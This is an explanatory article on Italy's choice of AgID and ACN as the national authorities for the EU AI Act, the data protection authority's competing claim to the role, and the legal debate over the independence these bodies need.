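# Italy's choice of AgID and ACN to enforce the EU AI Act, and the data protection authority's objections

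## What the AI Act requires of national authorities, and the three Italian bodies

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, leaves most of its enforcement to authorities that each member state chooses. In Law 132/2025 of 23 September 2025, Italy chose two government agencies, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's independent data protection authority, had asked for the job in 2024. The dispute since then has mostly been about whether agencies that answer to the Prime Minister are independent enough to enforce the Act.

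The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, requires only disclosure in some other cases, and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product already covered by EU safety rules, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes uses in biometrics, hiring, policing and the courts. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in the product category. Its preamble lists the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason.

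Every member state needs at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects the systems themselves. In Italy AgID is the notifying authority. ACN is the general market surveillance authority and the contact point for the EU, but other bodies supervise some systems instead. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for securities and insurance supervise AI in financial services. Since July 2026 the AI Office, a unit inside the European Commission, has had sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those inside very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

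### From certification to inspection

Suppose an Italian company writes software that infers callers' emotions from their voices and wants to sell it to call centres. Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses listed in Annex III, and biometric systems are currently the only systems in that annex for which the Act may require outside certification. The company may assess its own product if it has followed recognised European standards throughout; otherwise, it must go to a certifier.

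AgID's work starts before the company applies for a certificate. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) describes how a testing firm that wants to certify AI systems applies to the notifying authority with a description of its activities, proof of competence in the type of system concerned and an accreditation certificate. If the firm meets the criteria, AgID endorses it as a "notified body". The notified body then examines the emotion software, with access to the data sets behind it and the right to request more tests, and issues a certificate. The certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system like this one, and at most five for AI in products. AgID monitors the notified body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status, but does not examine the software itself.

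According to the European Commission's *Article 28* page, a notifying authority must avoid conflicts of interest with certifiers, may not sell consultancy services, and must leave the final decision on a certifier to people who did not assess it. Novelli and colleagues consider these rules weak because the Act does not specify how to prevent conflicts of interest in practice or who should check.

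ACN's part begins once the software is on sale. Say that callers complain. The European Commission's *Article 74* page sets out what a market surveillance authority can then demand: full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. Source code is harder to get. The authority has to make a reasoned request, it must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and tests based on the data and documents must have run out or proved insufficient. If ACN finds a breach, it orders the company to correct the software, withdraw it or recall it. A company that does nothing faces a provisional ban on the national market, and the Commission and other countries' authorities then have three months to object, as the legal scholar Cappai, in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, explains. Fines are also possible. (The Italian authorities got their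 detailed powers only with Decree 179/2026, of 7 October 2026.)

Political pressure could affect either stage, but it matters more at inspection, because the bodies inspected may be part of the state, such as ministries, police forces and courts that use AI systems.

### Functional and structural independence

An authority has functional independence if nobody instructs it on how to decide cases, whichever part of the state it belongs to. It has structural independence if its appointments, budget, staff and policy direction are separate from the government. For example, a tax agency under a finance ministry can have functional but not structural independence if the minister picks its director and sets its priorities for the year but cannot say which taxpayers to audit. The usual argument for structural independence is that formal freedom from instructions is fragile without it, because a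 director who hopes for reappointment may follow the minister's wishes without being told to.

| Legal text | Authorities covered | Requirement | Kind of independence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 70(1), AI Act | All notifying and market surveillance authorities | Powers exercised "independently, impartially and without bias" | Functional |
| Article 74(8), AI Act | Market surveillance authorities for certain uses in policing, borders, justice and elections | A data protection authority, or a body that meets Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680 | Functional and structural |
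| Article 52, GDPR | Data protection authorities | "Complete independence" | Functional and structural |

Article 70(1), on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently to safeguard the objectivity of their work. Their members must also refrain from acts incompatible with their duties. The article does not specify who appoints the head of an authority, for how long, or on what grounds the head can be removed. Article 70(3) requires adequate funding and enough permanent staff, whose expertise must include data protection, fundamental rights and cybersecurity, but a government can meet that requirement for one of its own agencies.

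The preamble fits this reading. It lets states appoint "any kind of public entity", according to the European Commission's *Recital 153* page. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it, so whichever public entity a state appoints must still act independently. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) examined the 14 national plans that were public in July 2025, some of them unofficial, and found that states generally relied on existing institutions. Data protection authorities appeared mainly as market surveillance authorities, though some states left them out.

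Cappai regards Article 70 as neutral, since naming the Garante would satisfy it and a different arrangement might too. Three Italian campaign groups (Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes) read the same article as excluding government agencies in *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025). This disagreement was at the centre of the dispute while the Italian bill was in Parliament.

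Article 74(8) leaves a government much less room. It applies to the following high-risk systems, the "reserved areas":

- biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III), in so far as their use is for law enforcement, border management, or justice and democracy;
- law enforcement systems (point 6), for example software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending;
- migration, asylum and border control systems (point 7), for example tools that help officials to examine visa or asylum applications;
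- systems for the administration of justice and democratic processes (point 8), for example tools that help a judge to research the law, or that aim to influence how people vote.

For all of these, a state must name its data protection authority or another body designated "pursuant to the same conditions" as in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the companion law to the GDPR on data protection in policing and criminal justice. The market surveillance authority for these reserved areas has a larger role than those for other areas. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, it also certifies biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use, if those systems need outside certification.

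The directive requires the authority to be free from direct and indirect outside influence, and forbids it to seek or take instructions. The authority chooses its own staff, who answer only to its members, and has a separate public budget large enough not to compromise its independence. Members serve for at least four years and can be removed early only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the conditions for the post. The government may appoint them, provided that the procedure is transparent. The campaign groups concede this, but argue that the directive's chapter on supervisory authorities, taken as a whole, describes bodies outside the government's policy direction, whoever appoints their members. That seems right, given the ban on taking instructions, but appointment by a Prime Minister is not enough to disqualify a body.

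The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, sets nearly identical conditions for data protection authorities. Its phrase "complete independence" predates the regulation, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in Commission v Austria (2012). The Court accepted that members of Austria's data protection commission had functional independence, since they took no instructions in their work. It held that this was not enough because the member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official supervised by a superior, the commission's office was part of the Federal Chancellery, and the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about the commission's work. Article 70(1) of the AI Act does not use the phrase, which is the main textual reason for not applying the ruling to AI authorities in general. The phrase does apply in the reserved areas, through the directive.

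### What Article 77 gives the Garante

A data protection authority has a role in enforcement even where it is not a market surveillance authority. Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including data protection authorities and equality bodies, obtain any documentation that exists under the AI Act if they need it for their own mandate. Since the amendments of July 2026, they obtain it through the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents without undue delay and, where necessary, get them from the company first. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone has broken fundamental rights law, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

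Where ACN is in charge, the Garante depends on it for the AI Act file and for the test. Cappai thought the Italian bill was weak here because it had no provision for cases where ACN ignores or refuses a request.

The amending regulation preserves the powers that rights bodies hold under other laws, including the Garante's considerable powers under the GDPR. In March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Garante used the GDPR to impose an urgent temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data for ChatGPT, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on that data and the lack of age checks for users. It suspended the order the next month and required a list of changes. But the GDPR covers only the processing of personal data, so a high-risk system that is inaccurate, or that no human can properly oversee, may breach the AI Act without giving the Garante grounds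 to act under the GDPR.

### How the law sets up AgID, ACN and the Garante

The Prime Minister's office approved AgID's statute in a 2014 decree, *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale*. The President of the Republic's *Decreto-legge 14 giugno 2021, n. 82* established ACN, and the table follows the decree's wording as of November 2024. The Garante's rules come from the GDPR and Italy's Privacy Code, Legislative Decree 196/2003.

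| | AgID | ACN | Garante |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment and removal of the head | The Prime Minister or a delegated minister appoints | The Prime Minister appoints and removes, after a Cabinet decision and notice to parliamentary committees | Parliament elects four members, two from each chamber, who choose a president; early removal only on the GDPR's narrow grounds |
| Term | Three years, renewable | Up to four years, renewable for up to four more | Seven years, not renewable |
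| Policy direction | The Prime Minister or a delegated minister | The Prime Minister | None from the government |
| Budget | A three-year agreement with the Prime Minister's office sets targets and funding | A committee of ministers gives an opinion on the budget and accounts | A dedicated fund in the state budget, which the Garante manages; the Court of Auditors checks the accounts |
| Other work | Digital public services; promotion of digital innovation and AI | National cybersecurity, including incident response and inspections | Data protection in the public and private sectors |

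AgID and ACN each have their own legal personality and formal autonomy over their organisation, accounts and finances. AgID's statute lists impartiality among its objectives, but it also puts the agency under the "direction and supervision" of the Prime Minister or a delegated minister, and makes its director general responsible for carrying out their directives. Its steering committee includes representatives of the Prime Minister's office and several ministries. The government has also been involved in appointing AgID's director general. A Prime Minister's decree appointed one in January 2020, and according to papers published by AgID, the minister for digital transition confirmed him in April 2021, two months after a new government took office.

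AgID also has a stake in the spread of AI. Its 2014 statute gave it the task of promoting digital innovation in Italy, and Law 132/2025 made it responsible for promoting the development of AI as well as acting as notifying authority. ACN has a similar task for AI in cybersecurity. Cappai objects to combining such roles, arguing that the AI Act needs both political direction and independent supervision, and that the institutions in charge of each should be as separate as possible. He also points out that the EU did not follow this model itself when it placed the AI Office inside the Commission. The risk with AgID is rather indirect, since it approves certifiers and does not inspect AI systems, but an agency that wants Italian AI to grow might be lenient about who may certify it.

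With ACN, the tension comes from its national security role. Its founding law created it to protect national interests in cybersecurity. It drafts the national cybersecurity strategy, runs the national team that responds to computer incidents, and accredits specialised units of the defence and interior ministries to assess the security of their own systems. It can also ask the armed forces and the police for help. This background is partly an advantage, because ACN has technical staff and, unlike AgID and the Garante, already inspects and fines organisations under cybersecurity law. In the reserved areas, though, it would inspect AI systems belonging to police forces it works with.

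It is also hard to see how ACN could qualify for those areas under its 2021 law. The Prime Minister issues cybersecurity directives and all provisions needed for the agency's organisation and functioning. The article that lets the Prime Minister remove the director general specifies no grounds for removal. A single appointment at ACN can last at most four years, which is the minimum term under Directive 2016/680.

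## February to August 2024: the Garante asks for the role and the government chooses AgID and ACN

The Garante asked to supervise the AI Act before Italy had an AI bill. In early 2024, a Chamber of Deputies committee studying AI and Italian industry invited evidence from the Garante's president, the jurist Pasquale Stanzione. In *Memoria del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, Stanzione asked the committee to consider making the Garante the supervisor for the whole Act, as he had suggested at a hearing two years earlier.

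Much of his evidence was about the Garante's experience with AI. He pointed out that the EU had already regulated part of AI in the GDPR of 2016, because Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The Garante had dealt with facial recognition for the police, algorithms used against tax evasion, AI in health care and the management of gig workers. In September 2023, the Court of Cassation had upheld one of its gig-economy decisions in full. The Garante had also set up an AI unit in 2021, two years before its French counterpart did.

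Stanzione also supported his case with a complaint by the previous government, which had told Parliament that the AI Act would be costly and slow to put into practice because it relied on skills that were hard to find in the member states. He argued that the Garante already existed and could start quickly. The new government soon made a similar argument for AgID and ACN.

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024. On 25 March the Garante made its request formal in Stanzione's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a.* (2024), a report addressed to the presidents of both chambers and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities advise parliaments and governments, but their advice is not binding.

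### The arguments in the March report

Stanzione first argued that AI supervisors should have strict guarantees of independence because AI affects fundamental rights so widely. He took the independence requirement in Article 70 to follow from the Act's purpose of protecting those rights. In his earlier evidence, he had explained the link between rights and independence with the political philosopher Norberto Bobbio's idea that majority rule reaches its limits where individual freedoms are at stake, which implies that a body answering to the majority is poorly suited to protect them.

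This argument is convincing when the state uses AI, for example to examine asylum applications. It is much less convincing for an AI component in a lift, where the main concern is safety. The EU's lawmakers seem to have made roughly the same distinction, because they required structural independence only in the reserved areas. The argument would also support giving the role to any independent authority, and Italy has several, so choosing the Garante requires further reasons.

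One such reason was the Garante's experience with automated decisions under Article 22. That experience covers only part of the job, because Article 22 concerns how a decision about a person is made and whether a human can intervene. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack, and an enforcer has to be able to test for this. Stanzione gave less support for the Garante's ability to do so. In his evidence to the Chamber, he mentioned the AI unit's contacts with European standards groups and a 2022 agreement with CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computer science, but he gave no staff numbers.

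He also argued that Italy would have to give the Garante some of the work anyway, writing that the Act "expressly obliges" states to name data protection authorities for certain tasks. He quoted Article 74(8) on the reserved areas but left out that the article lets states name an equally independent body instead. Italy was therefore not obliged to name the Garante.

It is harder to argue from the reserved areas that the Garante should enforce the whole Act. Since lawmakers singled out some systems for data protection authorities, the natural reading is that they left the choice open for the rest. Stanzione found some support in Article 74(9), which makes the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions. That is a good parallel for AI in ministries and police forces, but not for AI that private companies sell to each other.

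His most practical argument was that a single authority would spare companies and citizens conflicting decisions and duplicate paperwork. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a city that wants to use an AI system to decide who is eligible for a benefit must assess the effects on fundamental rights and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment, which covers many of the same facts and is supervised by the Garante. If a different authority enforces the AI Act, the two may give the city different answers.

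However, no single body could have covered the whole Act, which leaves most AI in finance to the financial regulators. Giving everything else to the Garante would also have created a new boundary with cybersecurity law, where ACN is in charge. How much a single authority would simplify depends on how many AI systems use personal data. Stanzione wrote that most do. Interviewed in October 2024 for *Italy's approach to implementing EU's AI rulebook* (Bertuzzi, 2024), AgID's director general, Mario Nobile, pointed instead to Italy's exports in industrial components and cars, sectors that use very little personal data. Most of the uses in Annex III involve judgements about people, which supports Stanzione's view, but AI in machinery often does not, which supports Nobile's.

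### What was unlawful and what was only inadvisable

Stanzione advised appointing the Garante but did not call it unlawful to choose other authorities. He said the appointment "would be appropriate", and he could only "suggest" that Parliament and the government reflect on it. Choosing another authority, he argued, would lead to fragmentation, conflicts over who was competent and needless burdens.

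Stanzione argued that if Italy named other authorities, its law would also have to set up coordination mechanisms to safeguard the Garante's powers over personal data. Those powers rest on Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which both require independent supervision of data protection. He wrote that a law without such safeguards would violate both articles. A government that wanted AgID and ACN could therefore answer this objection with good rules on coordination. For the reserved areas, he described an obligation but did not say what would follow if Italy ignored it.

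### The European data protection bodies

Stanzione supported his case with Joint Opinion 5/2021, by the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the heads of the national data protection authorities. The two bodies had recommended making these authorities the national supervisors for AI. In the passage he quoted, they expected this to produce a more harmonised approach and a consistent interpretation of data processing rules across member states.

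The opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the EDPB was recommending its own members and was commenting on the Commission's first draft, under which each country would have one lead supervisor. The final Act lets states divide the work more freely.

The EDPB returned to the question in Statement 3/2024 of 16 July 2024, when the AI Act's final text was known. It recommended data protection authorities for the reserved areas and asked states to consider them for the other Annex III systems, particularly those likely to affect people's data protection rights. This request was narrower than the 2021 one, and neither document binds member states.

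### The bill and the government's reasons

The government made a different choice within a month of the March report. On 23 April, the cabinet approved a bill proposed by Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio (Consiglio dei ministri press release, 2024). It reached the Senate on 20 May as no. 1146.

Article 18 of the bill named AgID and ACN as "national authorities for artificial intelligence". It divided the main tasks between them as Law 132/2025 later did, and already gave both a role in promoting AI. According to a research dossier by the Senato della Repubblica, the agencies would jointly run "sandboxes" (test environments for new AI systems), after consulting the defence ministry about systems with both civilian and military uses. The dossier also describes a coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office that would help the agencies work with each other and with other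 public bodies. It would consist of the two directors general and the head of the Prime Minister's department for digital transformation.

Article 18 left the Garante's powers as they were. It is doubtful that this met Stanzione's legal condition, because he had asked for mechanisms and the only one in the article was a committee on which the Garante had no seat. The Senate's researchers advised Parliament to consider defining how the committee would work and what principles would protect its cooperation with independent authorities.

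The bill also provided no new money for supervision. The Dipartimento per il programma di Governo's *Analisi del quadro normativo in materia di Intelligenza artificiale* (2024), a government guide to the bill, said that public bodies would have to carry out nearly all of its measures with their existing staff and funds.

The government gave its reasons in an impact analysis that the Prime Minister's office sent to the Senate on 24 May, printed in the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). It explained the choice of AgID and ACN in one sentence: relying on existing authorities fitted the need to use their expertise "in particularly specialised fields such as cybersecurity". This is a good reason not to create a new authority, but it does not explain why the government preferred these two to the Garante, which was also an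 existing authority with expertise. The analysis does not mention the Garante's request. The government held no public consultation, but it consulted several ministries, a committee of experts and the Commission department responsible for digital policy.

The same analysis twice calls AgID and ACN "two independent authorities". In Italy that term usually refers to bodies the government does not direct, such as the Garante, and in that sense the description is wrong. The government may have meant functional independence, which is all that Article 70 requires outside the reserved areas. But one would then expect the bill to prohibit instructions in individual cases, and the Senate's summary of Article 18 mentions no such rule.

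According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Video e immagini alterati con l'intelligenza artificiale*, Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation, called the bill "a good-quality product" when he presented it. He said the Prime Minister's office would write the national strategy, while the two agencies would monitor and supervise.

CINI's *AI Act* (2024) summarises a panel discussion, held soon after the bill reached the Senate, in which speakers from both agencies were cautious. Massimiliano Pucciarelli of AgID thought it was too early to make predictions and expected the agencies and the Garante to work well together whomever Parliament chose. Paolo Atzeni of ACN described the tasks the bill would give his agency and noted that the bill was still at a very early stage.

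Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, was on the same panel and was more critical. He wanted a clear line between promoting AI and protecting people from it, above all where the government itself uses AI. He also saw a systemic problem in a government funding the bodies that supervise it. The first point applies directly to Article 18, which gave both agencies a promotional role. The second applies in part to the Garante too, which is also funded from the state budget. Scorza also said that many provisions of the GDPR remained unapplied and that its system for joint decisions by European authorities was too slow for the technology. A government could have cited this as a reason not to have data protection authorities enforce the AI Act.

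In an October interview with Bertuzzi, Nobile defended the expertise argument more fully than the impact analysis does. He said a regulator does not acquire such complex skills "overnight by hiring 50 people". It also needs constant monitoring and regular exchange with scientists, he argued, and AgID had partnerships with nearly all of Italy's leading scientific universities. But he also wanted to balance enforcement of the Act with an industrial strategy that encourages companies to use AI. Scorza and Cappai had both objected to this combination.

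### What the Garante asked for in August

On 3 July Stanzione presented the Garante's annual report to Parliament with a speech (Stanzione 2024, in *Regolare il futuro*). According to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il Garante l'IA deve darsi dei limiti per non minacciare i diritti*, he said the AI Act contains "a specific reservation of competence" for data protection authorities. The article described his words as veiled criticism of the government. Business24 reported that he again invited the government to choose the Garante. On 24 July the Garante gave evidence on the bill to two Senate committees sitting jointly.

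On 2 August the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali adopted a formal opinion requested by the Prime Minister's office, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024). In it, the Garante "takes note" of the government's choice while repeating what it had said in March and at the July hearing. It approves the bill subject to ten groups of conditions and adds one non-binding observation. Many of the conditions concern other matters, such as age checks, health data and AI at work. In those about the enforcement authorities, the Garante changes its request and sets out how it could work alongside AgID and ACN.

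| Request | Article of the bill | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A say on the national AI strategy | 17 | Condition |
| A seat for one of its board members on the coordination committee | 18 | Condition |
| Case files from AgID and ACN where data protection is at issue, and a request for its opinion on those cases | 18 | Condition |
| A more explicit clause preserving its powers | 18 | Condition |
| Designation for the reserved areas, with procedures for coordination | 22 | Condition |
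| Rules on who authorises real-time biometric identification by the police | 22 | Condition |
| Adequate involvement in test environments | 22 | Condition |
| Listing among the bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the AI Act | None | Observation |

The exchange of files would probably have made the most difference in daily work. Article 77 lets the Garante ask for documents, but it must first know that a case exists. Under the August proposal, AgID and ACN would have had to send the files without being asked. In return, the Garante offered only to pass on information when its own cases raised matters for the agencies. The committee seat would have mattered less, because the Garante would have had one member out of four on a body based at the Prime Minister's office.

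The AI Act lets states allow the police to identify people in public spaces in real time, for instance by facial recognition, if a court or an independent administrative authority authorises it. In its reasoning, the Garante hoped to be that authority, but its condition on biometric identification was only that the law should name the authority.

The request for the reserved areas had the strongest legal basis, but the Garante again presented its own designation as an obligation and left out the alternative in Article 74(8), even though the final Act had been published three weeks earlier. The quotation also mentions only law enforcement systems and omits the March report's points on migration and justice, apparently by mistake.

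The Garante probably made the Article 77 listing a mere observation because it already enforces a fundamental right, so the Act itself gives it the rights under that article.

The conditions did not bind the government or Parliament. They also came more than ten weeks after the bill reached the Senate, so any change to Article 18 had to pass as an amendment.

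## September 2024 to September 2025: the argument over independence and the passing of Law 132/2025

On 2 August 2024, the day the Garante adopted its opinion, the government notified the European Commission of the bill. Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires member states to submit drafts that contain "technical rules" for products or online services, so that the Commission can check them for conflicts with EU law before a national parliament votes. If it finds any, it can issue a "detailed opinion", which does not bind the state but extends the period in which the state may not adopt the draft. A state that ignores the opinion also risks an infringement procedure, which can end in the EU's Court of Justice.

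The Commission sent Italy a detailed opinion, C(2024) 7814, on 4 or 5 November 2024 (accounts differ). Critics of AgID and ACN soon cited it to support their case. Published accounts disagree about what the Commission wrote on independence, which determines whether the opinion does support the critics.

### The Commission's detailed opinion

The EU law scholar Burelli (2025) gives the shortest account of the Commission's opinion, in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*. Relying on the record of a Chamber of Deputies sitting of 11 November 2024, she names only two provisions that the opinion addressed. Article 5 told public bodies to favour AI suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italian data centres, and Article 23 required labels on AI-generated content. On this account, the Commission did not object to the choice of authorities.

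*AI Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, has a much longer list that includes the bill's definition of AI models, the information due to patients, limits on AI in the professions and the courts, penalties, and "the need for independence of national AI authorities". The campaign groups Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes also report a passage on independence, which they learned of from the papers of the Senate's EU affairs committee.

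The longer account is probably right. As Agrati (2025) explains in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, the technical rules in the notified bill were in Articles 5 and 23, which may be why the Chamber's record mentions only those. The Senate also later changed other articles as the Commission wanted, according to Hogan Lovells. For example, the original bill entitled patients to information about the benefits of an AI system and the logic of its decisions. The Commission advised limiting this to the fact that AI was in use, and the Senate made that change.

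It is less clear which authorities the Commission's remark on independence covered. According to the campaign groups, the Commission wrote about the national competent authorities in general and held them all to the standard of Directive (EU) 2016/680. If so, it was objecting to both AgID and ACN.

The Commission probably meant only the authority for the reserved areas. The AI Act applies the directive's conditions to those areas alone, and a detailed opinion cannot extend them to others. Hogan Lovells also mentions independence alongside a comment on AI in the courts, one of the reserved areas.

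The best evidence is a later letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, which Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director-general for digital policy, sent to all member states in June 2025. Viola asked each state to show that its authority for the reserved areas was a data protection authority or met the directive's conditions. He asked what powers the other market surveillance authorities had and the reasons for any departure from the Act's default choices. He also asked how notifying authorities avoided conflicts of interest and whether they had enough qualified staff. He did not ask whether the notifying authorities or the other market surveillance authorities were independent of the government.

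The narrow reading is more likely, but the point remains unsettled because the letter does not interpret the opinion sent to Italy. The bill made ACN responsible for supervision without assigning the reserved areas to another body. Even on the narrow reading, Italy therefore had to make ACN meet the directive's conditions or assign those areas elsewhere. The broad reading would matter mainly for AgID and for ACN's work on private companies.

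### The case against government agencies

In January 2025 the campaign groups also argued that Article 70 of the AI Act itself rules out AgID and ACN. They wrote that "independent" means outside the government's policy direction, with members appointed through a procedure that keeps the executive from influencing the choice. They argued that AgID and ACN meet neither condition, and that Italy had a well-established alternative in its independent authorities, such as the Garante, the anti-corruption authority and the competition authority.

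This describes the two agencies accurately, but the definition comes from Italian administrative law. The AI Act applies in 27 countries that organise their administrations differently, so the Italian distinction between agencies and independent authorities cannot decide what Article 70 means. The article itself sets no rules on appointments. Burelli's review of the bill weakly supports the same conclusion. She looked for conflicts with the AI Act beyond those she attributed to the Commission, and listed some in the definitions, health care, the courts and the penalties, but none in the choice of authorities.

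The groups' case is stronger as policy advice. They feared that AI supervision would change with each government, and pointed out that changes of government were already one reason Italy had gone years without an AI strategy.

They did not want the Garante to have the job either. They argued that AI also raises questions of safety, ethics and economic policy, and that an existing body with its own agenda would give it too little attention. They proposed creating a new independent authority to approve and monitor certifiers, and making the competition authority, AGCM, the market surveillance authority.

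AGCM would have brought independence and experience of investigating large companies. But the groups chose it on the grounds that it already worked in market surveillance, and that reason is weak. AGCM polices how companies compete and treat consumers, whereas market surveillance under the AI Act means checking whether products meet technical requirements. Splitting the work between two bodies is also hard to reconcile with the groups' complaint about fragmentation.

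Opposition senators had meanwhile drafted a full alternative, drawing on the groups' proposals. Bill 1245 of 25 September 2024, the Senato della Repubblica's *Istituzione dell'Autorità nazionale per l'intelligenza artificiale e le neurotecnologie* (2024), would have created a single authority in Genoa for AI and for devices that record or stimulate brain activity. Its main features were:

- **Members.** Three people would serve one five-year term. Candidates would answer a public call, and a random draw would pick the names. Anyone who had held elected political office in the previous five years could not apply.
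- **Staff.** The authority would start with 50 permanent posts and could borrow 30 people from other public bodies until it filled them.
- **Money.** Online service companies with a turnover above €50 million would pay 0.035% of it each year, so a company with a turnover of €100 million would pay €35,000. The senators put the authority's cost at €10 million in 2025 and €15 million a year after that.

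The random draw would have taken away most of the government's choice over appointments, and the levy would have made the authority less dependent on the state budget. But the Prime Minister's office would still have written the call for candidates, and the cabinet could have dismissed all three members for prolonged inactivity if two-thirds of the relevant parliamentary committees agreed. Inactivity is not one of the grounds for early removal in Directive 2016/680, so even this authority probably would not have qualified for the reserved areas without changes.

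A dedicated authority also came up as an amendment to the government's bill, according to Hogan Lovells. Parliament kept AgID and ACN.

### Cappai's defence of a free choice

Cappai considered Article 70 neutral on the choice of authority. He called the Garante's wish to supervise the AI Act well-intentioned and pragmatic, but argued that choosing another authority would not in itself weaken data protection, since the Garante keeps all its powers under the GDPR.

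He then explained why a legislator might prefer a different body. The AI Act is partly a product safety law and partly a law on fundamental rights, and the two aims can conflict. A company that wants to check whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic minority may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects strictly. The AI Act allows such processing under certain conditions, and authorities may reasonably differ on how strictly to interpret those conditions.

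Cappai used the Garante's dealings with OpenAI to show how much room there is for such differences. After its urgent order of March 2023, the Garante formally accused the company of GDPR violations in January 2024. That May, a task force of the EU's data protection authorities published an interim report on ChatGPT. The report did not rule out that a company could rely on "legitimate interest", which does not require people's consent, to collect web data and train a model on it, if it took precautions such as excluding certain sources and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. In November the Garante warned OpenAI and the Italian publisher GEDI about a deal that would let ChatGPT summarise GEDI's news articles and let OpenAI train on them. The Garante considered their assessment of the privacy risks inadequate. Cappai thought the Garante tended to take the stricter of the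 available positions.

In April 2023, however, the Garante told OpenAI to rely on either consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training on its users' data, so it did not insist on the strictest option. Its application of the GDPR also does not show how it would have applied the AI Act.

Still, the case supports Cappai's main point that choosing an enforcer partly means choosing how strict enforcement should be, and that EU law leaves much of this choice to member states. This is less comfortable for the Italian government than it looks, because if agencies can read the same rules so differently, it matters a great deal who can influence them. The OpenAI case also concerned a private company, while the main worry about AgID and ACN is how they will treat ministries and the police.

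Cappai criticised how the bill organised cooperation. He did not think the Garante needed a say in the national AI strategy, since that is a political document. But he thought a seat on the coordination committee would not be enough, and he wanted to remove government departments from the committee and hold its meetings outside the Prime Minister's office. He thought the drafters had wrongly copied the European AI Board, where member states coordinate with each other.

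### The votes in Parliament

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025. According to Agrati, it accepted most of the Commission's criticisms. It deleted Article 23, adopted the AI Act's definitions and softened the preference for Italian data centres, which public bodies now "may" favour for "strategic" data. The Senate kept the designation of AgID and ACN but moved it from Article 18 to Article 20.

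The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. In written evidence in May 2025, the Garante reminded the deputies of its hearing and opinion of the previous summer. The Senate's text still gave the Garante no part in the strategy and no seat on the coordination committee, and the Chamber did not change this.

The Chamber removed a rule requiring AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, and added references to the GDPR and the Privacy Code to the article on children's use of AI, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), which prints the two chambers' texts side by side. The vote on 25 June was 136 to 94, with five abstentions, according to the Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a paper by the opposition Democratic Party. The party voted against the bill and complained of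 missing funds and weak protection for workers and sensitive data.

In July 2025, Agrati still feared an infringement procedure. Her doubts were about the remaining preference for Italian data centres and the bill's overlap with the AI Act. She did not discuss the choice of authorities.

The Senate gave the law its final approval at the third reading on 17 September, Fotina reported in *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*. The law is dated 23 September and entered into force on 10 October, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). By then Italy had missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities. Pinto found that some other states had not completed their designations a week before that date either.

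### Article 20 of Law 132/2025

The official text, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), divides Article 20 into five paragraphs.

| Paragraph | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Names AgID and ACN "national authorities for artificial intelligence" and leaves financial AI to the Bank of Italy, CONSOB (securities) and IVASS (insurance) |
| 1(a) | AgID promotes AI innovation and development, and approves and monitors certifiers |
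| 1(b) | ACN supervises AI systems, with inspections and penalties, and promotes AI for cybersecurity |
| 1(c) | The two agencies jointly run test environments, after consulting the defence ministry on dual-use systems and the justice ministry on systems for the courts |
| 2 | Designates AgID as notifying authority and ACN as market surveillance authority and EU contact point under Article 70 of the AI Act |
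| 3 | Requires the agencies to cooperate with other public bodies and independent authorities, and sets up the coordination committee at the Prime Minister's office |
| 4 | Preserves the "competences, tasks and powers" of the Garante and of AGCOM, the communications regulator |
| 5 | Adds AgID to the national cybersecurity unit, a body based at ACN that prepares for cyber crises |

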